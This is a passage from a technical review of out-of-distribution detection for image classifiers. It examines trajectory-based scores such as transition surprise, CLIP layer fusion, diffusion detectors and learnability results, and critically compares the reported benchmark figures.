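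Web-scale collections are harder to check because nobody has labelled the pictures by class and some collections are not public. A model trained on billions of captioned pictures has very probably seen dandelions and cracked mud. The test images are still OOD by the benchmark's definition, but a good result then shows only that the detector can recognise images outside the benchmark's class list. It is weaker evidence that the detector can recognise objects that are new to the network.

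Exposure could strongly affect how checkpoints rank. In Müller and Hein's survey, the best network trained only on ImageNet-1k, an EfficientNetV2-L, had an FPR95 of 34.6% with Mahalanobis++. Of the 24 networks trained on a larger labelled or captioned collection, 20 had a lower FPR95. An EVA02-L had the lowest, 17.7%, and is also the most accurate classifier in the survey.

However, more data can improve features in general, even without exposure to the particular OOD classes. If exposure were the main cause, the gains should be largest on SSB-hard. With Mahalanobis++, ImageNet-21K pretraining lowered the ConvNeXt-B's FPR95 from about 68% to 55% on SSB-hard, but from 50.5% to 28.8% on NINCO. The gain was also larger on NINCO for the ConvNeXtV2-B, SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B. This is evidence against the simplest version of the exposure explanation, but not against any role for exposure, since NINCO's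 classes may also occur in ImageNet-21K.

Krumpl and colleagues avoided the problem by using only networks trained on ImageNet-1k, but this excludes most of the strongest current models. To measure the effect, researchers could pretrain the same network twice, once on all of ImageNet-21K and once with the images in the SSB-hard classes replaced by the same number of other images.

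## Trajectory scores added to standard scores in paired experiments

The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores use only the final feature, so two images with the same final feature get the same score, even if their features differed in earlier layers. Trajectory scores are meant to use those differences.

The word "trajectory" has several unrelated meanings in this literature. It can mean the list of features that one image produces at successive layers of a classifier. Wang and Xiao use it for the path a final feature takes as they move it step by step under simulated forces. In work on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, it means the model's outputs for one image at a series of noise levels.

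Among trajectory scores, the layer-based version has the broadest tests on ImageNet. In *Representation Trajectories Matters*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) added one such score, transition surprise, to four standard scores and measured the change on 38 checkpoints. The experiment is paired because each comparison uses the same network and images with and without the added score.

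### How transition surprise works

Let z₁(x), …, z_L(x) be the features of image x at successive depths, ending with the final feature. A ViT-B has 12 blocks, which give 12 vectors of 768 numbers each. A ResNet-50 has four stages, whose features have different widths. De la Jara and colleagues average each stage's features over the image, then project them all to 2,048 entries with a fixed random matrix.

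They first compute the mean feature of every class at every depth. The sequence of means for class c is its class route, μ₁ᶜ, …, μ_Lᶜ. An image gets the route of the class whose mean is nearest to its final feature, so even an OOD image gets one. Subtracting the route leaves a residual at each depth:

$$
r_l(x)=z_l(x)-\mu_l^{\hat c}
$$

Here ĉ is the assigned class. The residuals describe how this image differs from a typical member of that class.

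Next, they train a small network f to predict each residual from the one before it. The network has two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and one copy handles all the transitions, with an extra input e_l that indicates the depth. It learns from ID images only, and the vision model itself doesn't change. The surprise is the sum of the squared prediction errors over all transitions l and entries d, each divided by the usual squared error for that entry:

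$$
D(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sum_d\frac{\bigl(r_{l+1,d}(x)-[f(r_l(x)+e_l)]_d\bigr)^2}{\hat\sigma_{l,d}^2}
$$

The scale σ̂² is the mean squared error on the ID images used for fitting, so each term averages 1 on those images. For a ViT-B, their sum averages 11 × 768 = 8,448. An error counts for more in terms where the predictor is usually accurate.

Suppose a network has three depths, with one number at each, and a class route of 1, 2, 4. Image P has states 1.5, 2.8 and 4.9, so its residuals are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Image Q has states 1.5, 2.3 and 4.9, so its residuals are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The predictor has learned that residuals grow by 0.1 per step, with a typical error of 0.1. The surprise is the sum of the squared errors after each is divided by this typical error. For P, the predictor expects 0.6 and 0.9, so the errors are 0.2 and 0 and the surprise is 4. For Q, it expects 0.6 and 0.4, so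 the errors are −0.3 and 0.5 and the surprise is 9 + 25 = 34. Both images end at 4.9, so a score based only on the final feature can't separate them.

### Combining it with a standard score

Surprise is high for unusual images, so its sign has to change to match the convention that a high score means ID. Let T̃ be minus the surprise and S̃₀ the standard score, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on held-out ID images. De la Jara and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts T̃ from S̃₀, keep what the line does not explain, and add it with a weight of 0.3:

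$$
S(x)=\tilde S_0(x)+0.3\,\bigl[\tilde T(x)-a\,\tilde S_0(x)-b\bigr]
$$

If the line is fitted on the same images as the rescaling, b is 0 and a is the correlation between the two scores. With a = 0.5, an image with S̃₀ = −1 and T̃ = −4 has an unexplained part of −3.5 and a combined score of −1 − 1.05 = −2.05.

Collecting terms gives S = (1 − 0.3a)S̃₀ + 0.3T̃, so the combined score is just a weighted sum of the two scores. Removing the explained part only prevents the overlap from being counted twice.

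De la Jara and colleagues fixed the weight of 0.3 in advance and used it everywhere, so they did not tune it on OOD images. In a later check on 17 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark, the average benefit was positive at every weight from 0.1 to 1. It levelled off near 0.5, while the worst increase in FPR95 on any single OOD set kept growing at higher weights.

The extra computation is small. For six representative networks on an RTX 4090 graphics card, the score added 0.29 to 0.36 milliseconds per image and 36 to 82 megabytes of memory.

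### Results on 152 pairs

The 38 checkpoints include vision transformers, Swin transformers, convolutional networks, DINOv2 and two CLIP models. De la Jara and colleagues tested each on five OpenOOD v1.5 benchmarks. They left MNIST out of the main counts because the standard scores were already almost perfect there. The other four benchmarks, which use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K as ID data, give 152 pairs of checkpoint and benchmark.

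Of the four standard scores, only X-Mahalanobis (Wei and colleagues, 2025) already uses intermediate layers. It combines features from several transformer layers before measuring the Mahalanobis distance. The table shows the reduction in FPR95, in percentage points, from adding transition surprise.

| Standard score | All OOD sets | Pairs improved | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 4.33 | 131 of 152 | 2.09 | 5.60 |
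| Relative Mahalanobis | 8.67 | 142 of 152 | 5.66 | 10.43 |
| X-Mahalanobis | 2.69 | 106 of 152 | 0.64 | 3.79 |
| kNN | 8.75 | 127 of 152 | 5.31 | 10.63 |

All four scores gained more on far OOD, although they had less room to improve there. With Mahalanobis++, FPR95 fell from 24.8% to 19.2% on far OOD and from 42.9% to 40.8% on near OOD. De la Jara and colleagues suggest that a near-OOD image often resembles a known class closely enough to follow that class's trajectory through the network, whereas a photograph of a texture departs from every class's trajectory early on.

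The gain also depended on the network. Averaged over the four benchmarks, adding surprise to kNN lowered FPR95 by 21.0 points on DeiT3-B but only 10.5 on the augreg ViT-B, though both have 12 blocks. On a Swin-B, it raised FPR95 by 0.84 points.

As in Müller and Hein's survey, the results are not fully independent. Each checkpoint appears four times, and the two ImageNet benchmarks use the same OOD sets. The three random seeds change the sample of ID images but not the vision model's weights. The counts are still good evidence that the effect is common among these checkpoints.

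### The gain is smaller on ImageNet-1K

Half of the pairs have CIFAR images as ID data, and the gains there were unusually consistent. With Mahalanobis++, all 76 CIFAR pairs improved, compared with 28 of 38 on ImageNet-200 and 27 of 38 on ImageNet-1K. Averaging the checkpoint results in the appendix to *Representation Trajectories Matters* gives these FPR95 values for ImageNet-1K:

| Standard score | Alone | With surprise | Reduction | Better / worse |
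|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 43.5 | 42.0 | 1.6 | 27 / 11 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.4 | 39.5 | 4.0 | 33 / 5 |
| X-Mahalanobis | 45.2 | 45.0 | 0.2 | 15 / 21 |
| kNN | 56.2 | 50.9 | 5.3 | 32 / 5 |

(Where the counts don't add up to 38, the remaining checkpoints showed no change to one decimal place.)

The reduction with Mahalanobis++ is barely a third of the headline figure. With X-Mahalanobis, the average hardly changes, and more checkpoints get worse than improve.

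The 11 checkpoints that got worse with Mahalanobis++ are three of the four Swin transformers and eight of the 17 convolutional networks. The largest increase was on the Swin-B, from 28.2% to 33.5%. All 17 plain transformers, which keep the same feature width throughout, improved, by 3.5 points on average. Plain transformers provide a state after every block, while the Swin and convolutional networks provide only four, which must be brought to a common width. This may make the paths of the Swin and convolutional networks less informative, although the checkpoints also differ in training and size.

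Adding surprise helps kNN more than it helps Mahalanobis++, but on 29 of the 38 checkpoints, Mahalanobis++ alone still had a lower FPR95 than kNN with surprise.

### Are the baselines fair?

For ImageNet, De la Jara and colleagues fitted the scores on 50 training images per class (50,000 in total, about 4% of the training set) and used another 30 per class for calibration. Sun and colleagues' results with a 1% bank suggest that using so few images need not hurt kNN's performance if k is reduced in proportion, from 1,000 to about 40. De la Jara and colleagues do not report their k. If it were 1,000, the k-th neighbour of every image would have to come from another class, because each class has only 50 images in the bank.

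On what appears to be the same augreg ViT-B/16, De la Jara and colleagues report an FPR95 of 50.1% for kNN and 27.8% for Mahalanobis++, compared with 54.3% and 28.3% in Müller and Hein's survey. The small sample did not weaken the baselines, at least on this network. More images per class would make the class routes more accurate too, so the gain with the full training set could be larger or smaller.

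De la Jara and colleagues don't say which class they treat as positive when computing FPR95, but they follow Müller and Hein's evaluation and report similar values, which suggests that they too use the ordinary convention. The direction of the result doesn't depend on the convention, because adding surprise to Mahalanobis++ also raised AUROC on 31 of the 38 ImageNet-1K checkpoints, and by an average of 0.8 points over all 38.

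Four other encoders were tested only on ImageNet, and their kNN results are identical for ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, probably because of a copying error. They are not among the 38, so this doesn't affect the counts above.

### Controls for the added score

Mixing two scores can help even if the second adds little, so De la Jara and colleagues repeated the experiment with other scores in place of surprise. They used 12 checkpoints on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, but not ImageNet-1K, and the first score was always Mahalanobis++. The table gives the reduction in FPR95, so a negative number means detection got worse.

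| Added score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition surprise | 4.75 | 2.05 | 3.40 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 3.71 | 2.54 | 3.12 |
| X-Mahalanobis | 2.10 | 0.82 | 1.46 |
| Random numbers | −0.51 | −1.07 | −0.79 |

Adding random numbers to the standard scores made all 24 cases worse, so the gain doesn't come from the mixing rule. On ImageNet-200, however, adding relative Mahalanobis helped slightly more than adding surprise. Relative Mahalanobis uses only the final feature, so a gain of this size doesn't require intermediate layers.

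Each score helped even when added after the other, so the two do not simply duplicate each other. Adding surprise after relative Mahalanobis lowered FPR95 by a further 2.71 points on average and helped in 21 of the 24 cases. In the opposite order, adding relative Mahalanobis second lowered FPR95 by a further 2.45 points. The total reduction was 5.84 points in both orders, but this match is not separate evidence, because the rule produces nearly the same weighted sum either way.

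### How well the path works alone

De la Jara and colleagues only use Surprise to correct another score in these experiments. They don't report FPR95 or AUROC for Surprise alone, so we can't tell from their results whether it is better than kNN.

The closest substitute in their main results is trajectory-Mahalanobis, a density score that summarises several layers. It is not the same as surprise, but it shows how a detector based on the whole path performs without a standard partner. These are average FPR95 values on ImageNet-1K, calculated from the same appendix:

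| Score | 17 plain transformers | 4 Swin transformers | 17 convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 62.0 | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 47.2 | 34.1 | 42.1 |
| X-Mahalanobis | 43.8 | 54.9 | 44.4 |
| Trajectory-Mahalanobis | 46.4 | 44.5 | 73.3 |
| Mahalanobis++ with surprise | 43.7 | 37.1 | 41.4 |

Trajectory-Mahalanobis beat kNN on 16 of the 17 plain transformers and lost to it on 15 of the 17 convolutional networks. On the ResNet-50, its FPR95 was 81.7%, against 55.1% for kNN. This ResNet-50 was trained with a newer recipe called A1, so the comparison doesn't apply directly to the ResNet-50s in earlier kNN papers.

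A separate experiment tested another trajectory detector, without adding a standard score, on five large pretrained encoders, again with ImageNet-1K as ID. The detector combined predictions of the next layer state with a static component. FPR95 averaged 46.1% with raw layer states and 38.1% after subtracting class-specific means at each layer. Subtracting one overall mean per layer instead gave 46.9%, so the improvement came from using class-specific means.

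The routes mattered much less in the combination with Mahalanobis++. On four networks with CIFAR-10 as ID, FPR95 was 17.68% with raw states and 17.21% with class-route residuals. Subtracting the class mean only at the last layer gave about half of this improvement, with an FPR95 of 17.45%. The routes may add less here because Mahalanobis++ already measures the distance to the class means.

### Does the order of the layers matter?

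Unlike the final feature, a path includes the earlier states and their order, so a gain over a final-feature score could come from either.

De la Jara and colleagues begin with a theoretical argument for recording the path. Let E be the final feature and R the earlier states, with distribution P for ID images and Q for OOD images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, splits into two parts:

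$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{R,E}\|Q_{R,E})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_E\|Q_E)+\mathbb E_{e\sim P_E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{R\mid E=e}\|Q_{R\mid E=e})
$$

The last term measures the information that the earlier states add about images with the same final feature. It is never negative, so using the path as well can't make an ideal detector worse. This holds for any additional measurement, and the term is zero if the measurement is useless. De la Jara and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't show that paths help in practice.

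The network is also deterministic, so the first recorded state determines all the later ones and already contains all the information in the path. Later states can only make that information easier for a simple detector to use.

To test whether an image's states at successive layers are related, De la Jara and colleagues predicted each residual from either the same image's previous residual or another image's. With ImageNet-200 as ID, the same-image prediction explained 72% of the variance on DeiT3 and 44% on a ResNet, while the prediction from another image explained none. Results were similar in all 16 combinations of network and data set. Successive states of an image are therefore closely related, but the experiment used only ID images and did not measure OOD detection.

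Results also stayed consistent when the layers were put in a different fixed order. This shows only that the original forward direction has no special importance, and predicting an earlier state from a later one was in fact easier than predicting forwards. Layer order could still carry information, because a fixed reordering removes none of it. If layer 7 always takes the place of layer 2, a predictor can learn the new arrangement.

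A better test would include a second detector of equal capacity that receives the same states as an unordered set. De la Jara and colleagues say this control is needed to show that order helps, but they do not report one.

The available evidence gives little reason to think that the order of the layers is essential. X-Mahalanobis pools layers without modelling the transitions between them, yet it averages 43.8% on plain transformers, almost the same as Mahalanobis++ with surprise at 43.7%. Adding surprise to X-Mahalanobis made no consistent difference on ImageNet-1K. With CIFAR-10 as ID, more elaborate sequence models, which could use the whole preceding path, were no better on average than the small predictor. However, X-Mahalanobis does worse than Mahalanobis++ on convolutional networks, so pooling layers does not fully replace modelling their transitions in every case.

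### Earlier scores that use intermediate layers

Jelenić and colleagues (2024) measured how smoothly features change between adjacent layers in text models. De la Jara and colleagues cite this measure as an earlier score based on the computation between layers, but its results do not cover photographs.

Fusion of intermediate layers has a more direct test on images. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), a team with the same first author as the transition-surprise work, used CLIP to score images without training it on ImageNet. They turned each class name into a text such as "a photo of a dog" and compared its embedding T_j, a vector from CLIP's text encoder, with the image's embedding I_l at layer l:

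$$
S^{(l)}(x)=\max_j\frac{\exp\bigl(\cos(I_l(x),T_j)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_k\exp\bigl(\cos(I_l(x),T_k)/\tau\bigr)}
$$

The constant τ controls how sharply the softmax favours the closest class. At the last layer, this softmax score is the existing maximum concept matching (MCM) score. To get a score from an earlier layer, Meza De la Jara and colleagues pass its feature through the projection that CLIP normally applies at the end. They then average the scores of several layers, always including the last.

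They choose the layers using only unlabelled ID images, which avoids tuning on OOD images. For each candidate combination, they make a histogram of the ID scores and calculate its entropy, which is low when the scores fall into a few bins. They keep the combination with the lowest entropy. However, a combination that gave every image the same score would have the lowest possible entropy and could not separate ID from OOD images.

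The results below are FPR95 values on Huang and Li's four test sets, with ImageNet-1K as ID.

| Network and score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, last layer (MCM) | 30.67 | 37.41 | 43.67 | 57.34 | 42.27 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, fused layers | 15.98 | 45.58 | 35.71 | 25.51 | 30.70 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, last layer (MCM) | 33.85 | 40.99 | 46.71 | 60.90 | 45.61 |
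| CLIP ViT-B/32, fused layers | 12.02 | 28.98 | 35.69 | 39.36 | 29.01 |

With the ViT-B/16, fusion roughly halved FPR95 on iNaturalist and Textures. FPR95 rose by 8 points on SUN but fell by 8 on Places, which is odd because the two collections contain such similar scenes. SUN was easier than Places in every other ImageNet result that Meza De la Jara and colleagues list, so the two values may have been swapped, though this would not change the average.

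A fixed average ignores the order of the layers, so these gains come from including the earlier states. They required combining layers, because a single intermediate layer rarely did better than the last one. Across seven types of vision model, combining layers helped the smaller CLIP models most and made little difference to supervised vision transformers. With a larger CLIP model, adding more layers eventually raised FPR95.

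Meza De la Jara and colleagues link this to how predictions develop across layers. In CLIP, the layers differ but often agree on the top class, so averaging combines related evidence. In supervised transformers, the early layers give nearly uniform class probabilities and contribute little. Transition surprise did help supervised transformers, possibly because it measures distances between features and doesn't depend on the early layers' class predictions.

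The CLIP results don't show whether fused layers beat kNN on the final feature, because the comparison does not include kNN. The published ResNet-50 results on these test sets are not a substitute, because they come from a different network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Running kNN on the same CLIP features would allow a direct comparison.

### Paths across noise levels

A researcher can use a diffusion model as a detector by adding noise to a test image at several strengths and recording how the model responds each time. Images unlike the model's training data are expected to produce different responses from images that resemble it. DiffPath (Heng et al., 2024) summarises this sequence of responses.

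Diffusion detectors are hard to compare because papers use different checkpoints, noise levels and numbers of passes through the model. For example, DiffPath's published average AUROC on small-image benchmarks was 0.931 with a checkpoint trained on photographs of faces but 0.850 with one trained on ImageNet.

In *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) held these conditions constant. They matched noise levels by signal-to-noise ratio and gave every method the same checkpoint. The main test covered 12 combinations of ID and OOD data, all at CIFAR scale. On two kinds of diffusion model, DiffPath averaged AUROCs of 0.778 and 0.792 with ten passes per image. A score from one internal state at one low noise level reached 0.886 and 0.919 with a single pass.

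This resembles the layer experiments, where access to an informative internal state seems to matter more than following a path. But Rouzoumka and colleagues changed both the number of noise levels and the part of the model they read, using internal features where DiffPath uses the output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the path. Their ImageNet tests used one diffusion model trained on images 64 pixels wide, while ImageNet classifiers usually receive images 224 pixels wide or more.

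DISC, the method in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026), keeps more of the information from each noise level. It compares the noisy image with the model's cleaned-up version using measures of pixel error, structure, perceptual similarity, texture and frequency. The values from all noise levels are combined into one vector. An isolation forest, which finds points that are easy to separate from the rest, turns this vector into an OOD score.

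With ImageNet as ID, DISC had an average AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.640 for Mahalanobis and 0.502 for MSP. DISC is mainly meant to identify the type of shift. A small classifier trained on its vectors identified the type correctly 62% of the time, compared with 34% for one trained on the combined outputs of the standard detectors.

These ImageNet results can't be ranked against the kNN results on Huang and Li's test sets or the OpenOOD v1.5 splits. Jaziri and colleagues used ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O, ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10 and MNIST as OOD data. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C show ImageNet classes in difficult or corrupted photographs, which the standard definition doesn't count as OOD. Their main comparison also leaves out kNN and FPR95. In that comparison MSP, the simplest baseline, had an AUROC of 0.502, no better than chance, but Sun and colleagues measured 0.820 for it on Huang and Li's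 sets. That is higher than the best AUROC in Jaziri and colleagues' comparison, 0.740. A fair ranking would require running the diffusion scores and kNN on the same ID and OOD photographs and reporting the image size and compute used for each.

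## Proofs about ranking, and an experiment that tests them

The comparisons so far hold for particular networks and test images. A proof can cover images that nobody has tested, but only where its assumptions hold. For OOD detection, the most important assumptions are about where the unknown images lie.

### When kNN matches a Bayes classifier

Sun and colleagues support their kNN score with a theorem that compares it to a Bayes classifier. A Bayes classifier works out the probability that an image is ID, given its feature z, and accepts the image if this probability is at least β. If a share ε of the test images is OOD, the probability is

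$$
p(\text{ID}\mid z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)+\varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(z)}
$$

where p_in and p_out are the densities of ID and OOD features.

The kNN distance provides an estimate of the ID density. If the k nearest of n training features lie within a distance r_k(z), the density around z is roughly the share k/n divided by the size of the region that holds them:

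$$
\hat p_{\text{in}}(z)=\frac{k}{n\,c\,r_k(z)^{m-1}}
$$

Here m is the number of entries in the feature and c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because normalised features lie on the surface of a sphere.

No training images exist from which to estimate the OOD density. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that OOD features spread evenly over the region where the ID density is low, and never occur elsewhere:

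$$
\hat p_{\text{out}}(z)=\begin{cases}c_0 & \text{if } \hat p_{\text{in}}(z)<t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
\qquad\text{with}\qquad t=\frac{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}
$$

The two rules then agree on every image. Where the estimated ID density is at least t, the OOD density is zero, so the probability of ID is 1 and the Bayes classifier accepts. Where the estimated ID density is below t, the probability of ID is below β and the classifier rejects. Since the density estimate falls as r_k grows, the density is at least t exactly when the distance is at most some fixed radius, which is the kNN rule. With ε = β = 0.5 and c₀ = 2, for example, t is 2. A feature with an ID density of 3 is then certainly ID, and one with an ID density of 1 has a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, of being ID.

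Sun and colleagues say in the proof that they chose the cut-off t to satisfy the theorem. This is less of a weakness than it sounds, because with a different cut-off c₁ the best rule would still be a threshold on the ID density, at the lower of c₁ and t. Users can't calculate this threshold without knowing ε and c₀, so in practice they set it to accept 95% of ID images.

The even spread matters much more. Suppose ID and OOD images are equally common, and many OOD photographs cluster at a feature A, where the ID density is 4 and the OOD density is 8. At feature B, the ID density is 1 and the OOD density is 0.1. An image at A has a 33% chance of being ID and an image at B has a 91% chance, but kNN ranks A as more ID-like because it measures only the ID density. This would happen with scene photographs that fall close to the training features.

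Benchmark results can also contradict the assumption. If OOD features occurred only in a low-density region that held less than 5% of the ID images, a perfect density estimate would give an FPR95 of 0%. On Sun and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50, kNN accepted 78% of the Places images as ID. Either the low-density region holds many more ID images than that, or some of the scene photographs fall outside it, or the density estimate is poor. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets only approximate OOD data that can appear anywhere.

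The theorem also concerns a Bayes classifier built from an estimated density, which may be far from the true one. Sun and colleagues cite a convergence result in which the error depends on the (m − 1)-th root of k/n and the square root of 1/k. For ImageNet, with k = 1,000, n = 1.2 million and m = 2,048, the second term is 0.03 but the first is 0.997, and more training images would hardly reduce the first. The estimate could be better than this if the features lie near a surface of much lower dimension, but the theorem does not establish that it is.

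### Why no method can learn to detect every kind of OOD data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked what a learner can achieve without assuming where OOD data lie. The learner sees n labelled ID images and picks a rule from a fixed family. Each rule either assigns an image to a known class or rejects it. Its risk R is the expected cost of its errors on a mixture D of ID and OOD images. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm A satisfies

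$$
\mathbb E\Bigl[R_D(A(\text{training images}))-\inf_h R_D(h)\Bigr]\le\epsilon_n,\qquad \epsilon_n\to 0
$$

where the infimum is the lowest risk that rules h in the family can approach. The same sequence εₙ must work for every mixture under consideration.

This fails as soon as ID and OOD images can overlap. In the extreme case, both kinds produce the same feature. If α is the share of OOD images, accepting the feature gives an error rate of α and rejecting it gives 1 − α. The better choice depends on α, which can't be estimated from ID training images, however many there are. When α is 0.9, a learner that accepts has an error rate of 90%, while rejecting would give 10%. A learner that rejects does equally badly when α is 0.1.

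Fang and colleagues express the requirement as a linear condition, which every learnable problem must meet:

$$
\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)
$$

Here R^in and R^out are the risks on ID and OOD images, and R^α is their weighted average. The condition means that a single rule can come close to the lowest risk on both kinds of image. In the example with α = 0.5, the left side is 0.5 but the right side is 0, because accepting is perfect for ID images and rejecting is perfect for OOD images. OOD detection is therefore not learnable over all possible distributions for any family that contains at least two ways of dividing images into accepted and rejected.

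Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for ID and OOD data that never coincide, under three conditions:

- for every possible image, the family contains a rule that rejects it;
- there is no upper limit on how many different images a rule in the family can accept;
- the family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

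A finite VC dimension normally makes classification learnable, but here it is an obstacle. Any set with more points than the VC dimension can be divided into ID and OOD in some way that no rule in the family reproduces, which can bring back the conflict between the two risks.

For fully connected neural networks, OOD detection without overlap between ID and OOD data is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, since each of the 150,528 values in a standard input usually has 256 levels. But the guarantee has little practical value, because a learner that memorised the ID images and rejected everything else would satisfy it once it had seen nearly all the images that occur. In the worst case, the number of training images it needs grows with the number of possible photographs.

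Other positive results restrict which distributions can occur. If there are finitely many possible ID distributions, detection is learnable exactly when each one has a single rule that is close to optimal on its ID data and on every OOD distribution that may accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can succeed when OOD images differ clearly from ID images in both class and style, as in far OOD, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

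*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, shows that AUROC has the same problem as risk, even though AUROC doesn't depend on the share of OOD images. If a family contains two rankings that order even one pair of images differently, no guarantee covers all distributions. Suppose the ID data are half image x and half image y. If all OOD images are x, ranking y higher gives an AUROC of 0.75 and ranking x higher gives 0.25. If all OOD images are y, the values swap. The training data are identical in both cases, so the learner has no basis for choosing between the rankings.

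These definitions of success are demanding because one rate of improvement has to hold for every distribution. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish this uniform requirement from a weaker, non-uniform one, which lets the amount of data needed vary with the distribution. They report that several of the negative results become positive under the weaker requirement. Results under either requirement don't predict how well kNN will do on a fixed dataset such as Textures.

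### A feature pulled toward class anchors

A feature near a known class looks in-distribution, so a detector might improve by pulling each feature toward the classes and measuring how close it gets. Wang and Xiao built such a detector to test whether this pull improves the ranking of ID and OOD images.

The detector normalises the final feature to a point q on the unit sphere. Each class c has K anchors a_cj, which are normalised training features. The affinity of q to the class is high when q is close to these anchors:

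$$
A_c(q)=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\phi\!\left(\frac{\|q-a_{cj}\|}{\sigma_{cj}}\right)
$$

The function φ decreases with distance (usually a Gaussian), and the width σ_cj controls how far an anchor's influence reaches. The sum of the affinities defines a landscape with a well around each class. The detector releases the feature from rest, and it accelerates downhill like a ball, following the equations of Hamiltonian mechanics. The score after T steps is the highest class affinity met on the way:

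$$
S_T(q_0)=\max_{0\le n\le T}\;\max_c\,A_c(q_n)
$$

With T = 0 the feature does not move. Extra steps cannot lower a score, because the maximum always includes the starting point.

Attraction can fail in two ways. One is that several classes pull on a feature, but its score depends only on the closest one, the winning class. Suppose the winning class pulls with (1, 0) and two others each pull with (−0.8, 0.6). The total is (−0.6, 1.2), so the feature moves away from the winning class even though the feature's summed affinity rises. Wang and Xiao proved that this can happen but found no example among the features they checked. It can't happen on the first step if only the winning class pulls.

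The other failure remains even then: motion may raise the scores of OOD images more than those of ID images.

### Newly correct and newly spoiled pairs

Because AUROC counts correctly ordered ID-OOD pairs, a change of scores matters only if it reverses pairs. When there are no ties, Wang and Xiao's formula is exact:

$$
\text{AUROC}_T-\text{AUROC}_0=\Pr(\text{newly correct pairs})-\Pr(\text{newly spoiled pairs})
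$$

With ties, half the change in the share of tied pairs has to be added.

Take two ID images with scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and two OOD images with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Now let every score rise:

| Pair (ID, OOD) | Scores before | Scores after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, first | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.95 and 0.65 | stays correct |
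| First, second | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.95 and 0.56 | stays correct |
| Second, first | 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.55 and 0.65 | stays wrong |
| Second, second | 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.55 and 0.56 | spoiled |

One in four pairs changes from correctly to incorrectly ranked and none changes the other way, so AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.50. The scores of three images rose by 0.05 each, but the second OOD image's score rose by 0.36.

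AUROC can fall even when ID images gain more on average than OOD images. If the first ID image's score had risen to 1.5 instead of 0.95, the average gain would have been 0.325 for ID images and 0.205 for OOD images. AUROC would still have fallen to 0.50, because that image already outscored both OOD images at 0.95.

### Near-ties decide the direction of small changes

A very small change in the scores can reverse only pairs that were almost tied. Suppose a refinement changes the score of image x from s₀(x) to about s₀(x) + ηr(x), where η is its strength. Let M₀ be the original ID score minus the original OOD score, and let U be the same difference in r. Wang and Xiao prove that, at η = 0,

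$$
\frac{d\,\text{AUROC}}{d\eta}=p_{M_0}(0)\cdot\mathbb E\bigl[U\mid M_0=0\bigr]
$$

The first factor is the density of pairs at a margin of zero, which measures how common near-ties are. The second is the average advantage the refinement gives the ID image in such a pair. If the density is 1.2 and tied ID images gain 0.1 less than their OOD partners per unit of η, the derivative is −0.12. A refinement of strength η = 0.05 would then lower AUROC by about 0.6 percentage points.

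The theorem requires a smooth distribution of margins and a remainder that is small for all images at once, so it does not automatically apply to a score that counts whole motion steps or takes a maximum along a path. Wang and Xiao therefore tested it with a simpler procedure that pushes each feature slightly away from its closest class centroid, and pushes harder when the classifier is less confident. The score is a weighted sum of MSP and the feature's cosine similarity to that centroid.

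OOD images lost more than ID images on average, which should raise AUROC. But in the 5% of pairs closest to a tie, the result depended on the data set. On two ImageNet-1K networks, OOD images lost more in these pairs too, and AUROC rose by 0.06 and 0.22 points. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, ID images lost more in the near-ties and AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 points, even though OOD images lost more on average over all pairs.

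The near-ties matched the direction of the AUROC change in 14 of 15 runs. Because both quantities come from the same images, this agreement checks that the push was small enough for the theorem to apply, but it is not an independent prediction. The AUROC changes are also too small to matter in practice.

### No reordering helps for every pair of distributions

Suppose a refinement changes the order of just two images, so that s(x) > s(y) but s_ref(x) ≤ s_ref(y). Wang and Xiao choose an ID distribution that always produces x and an OOD distribution that always produces y. The refinement then lowers AUROC from 1 to 0 if it reverses the order, or to 0.5 if the images now tie. So any refinement that changes an existing order makes detection worse for some pair of distributions.

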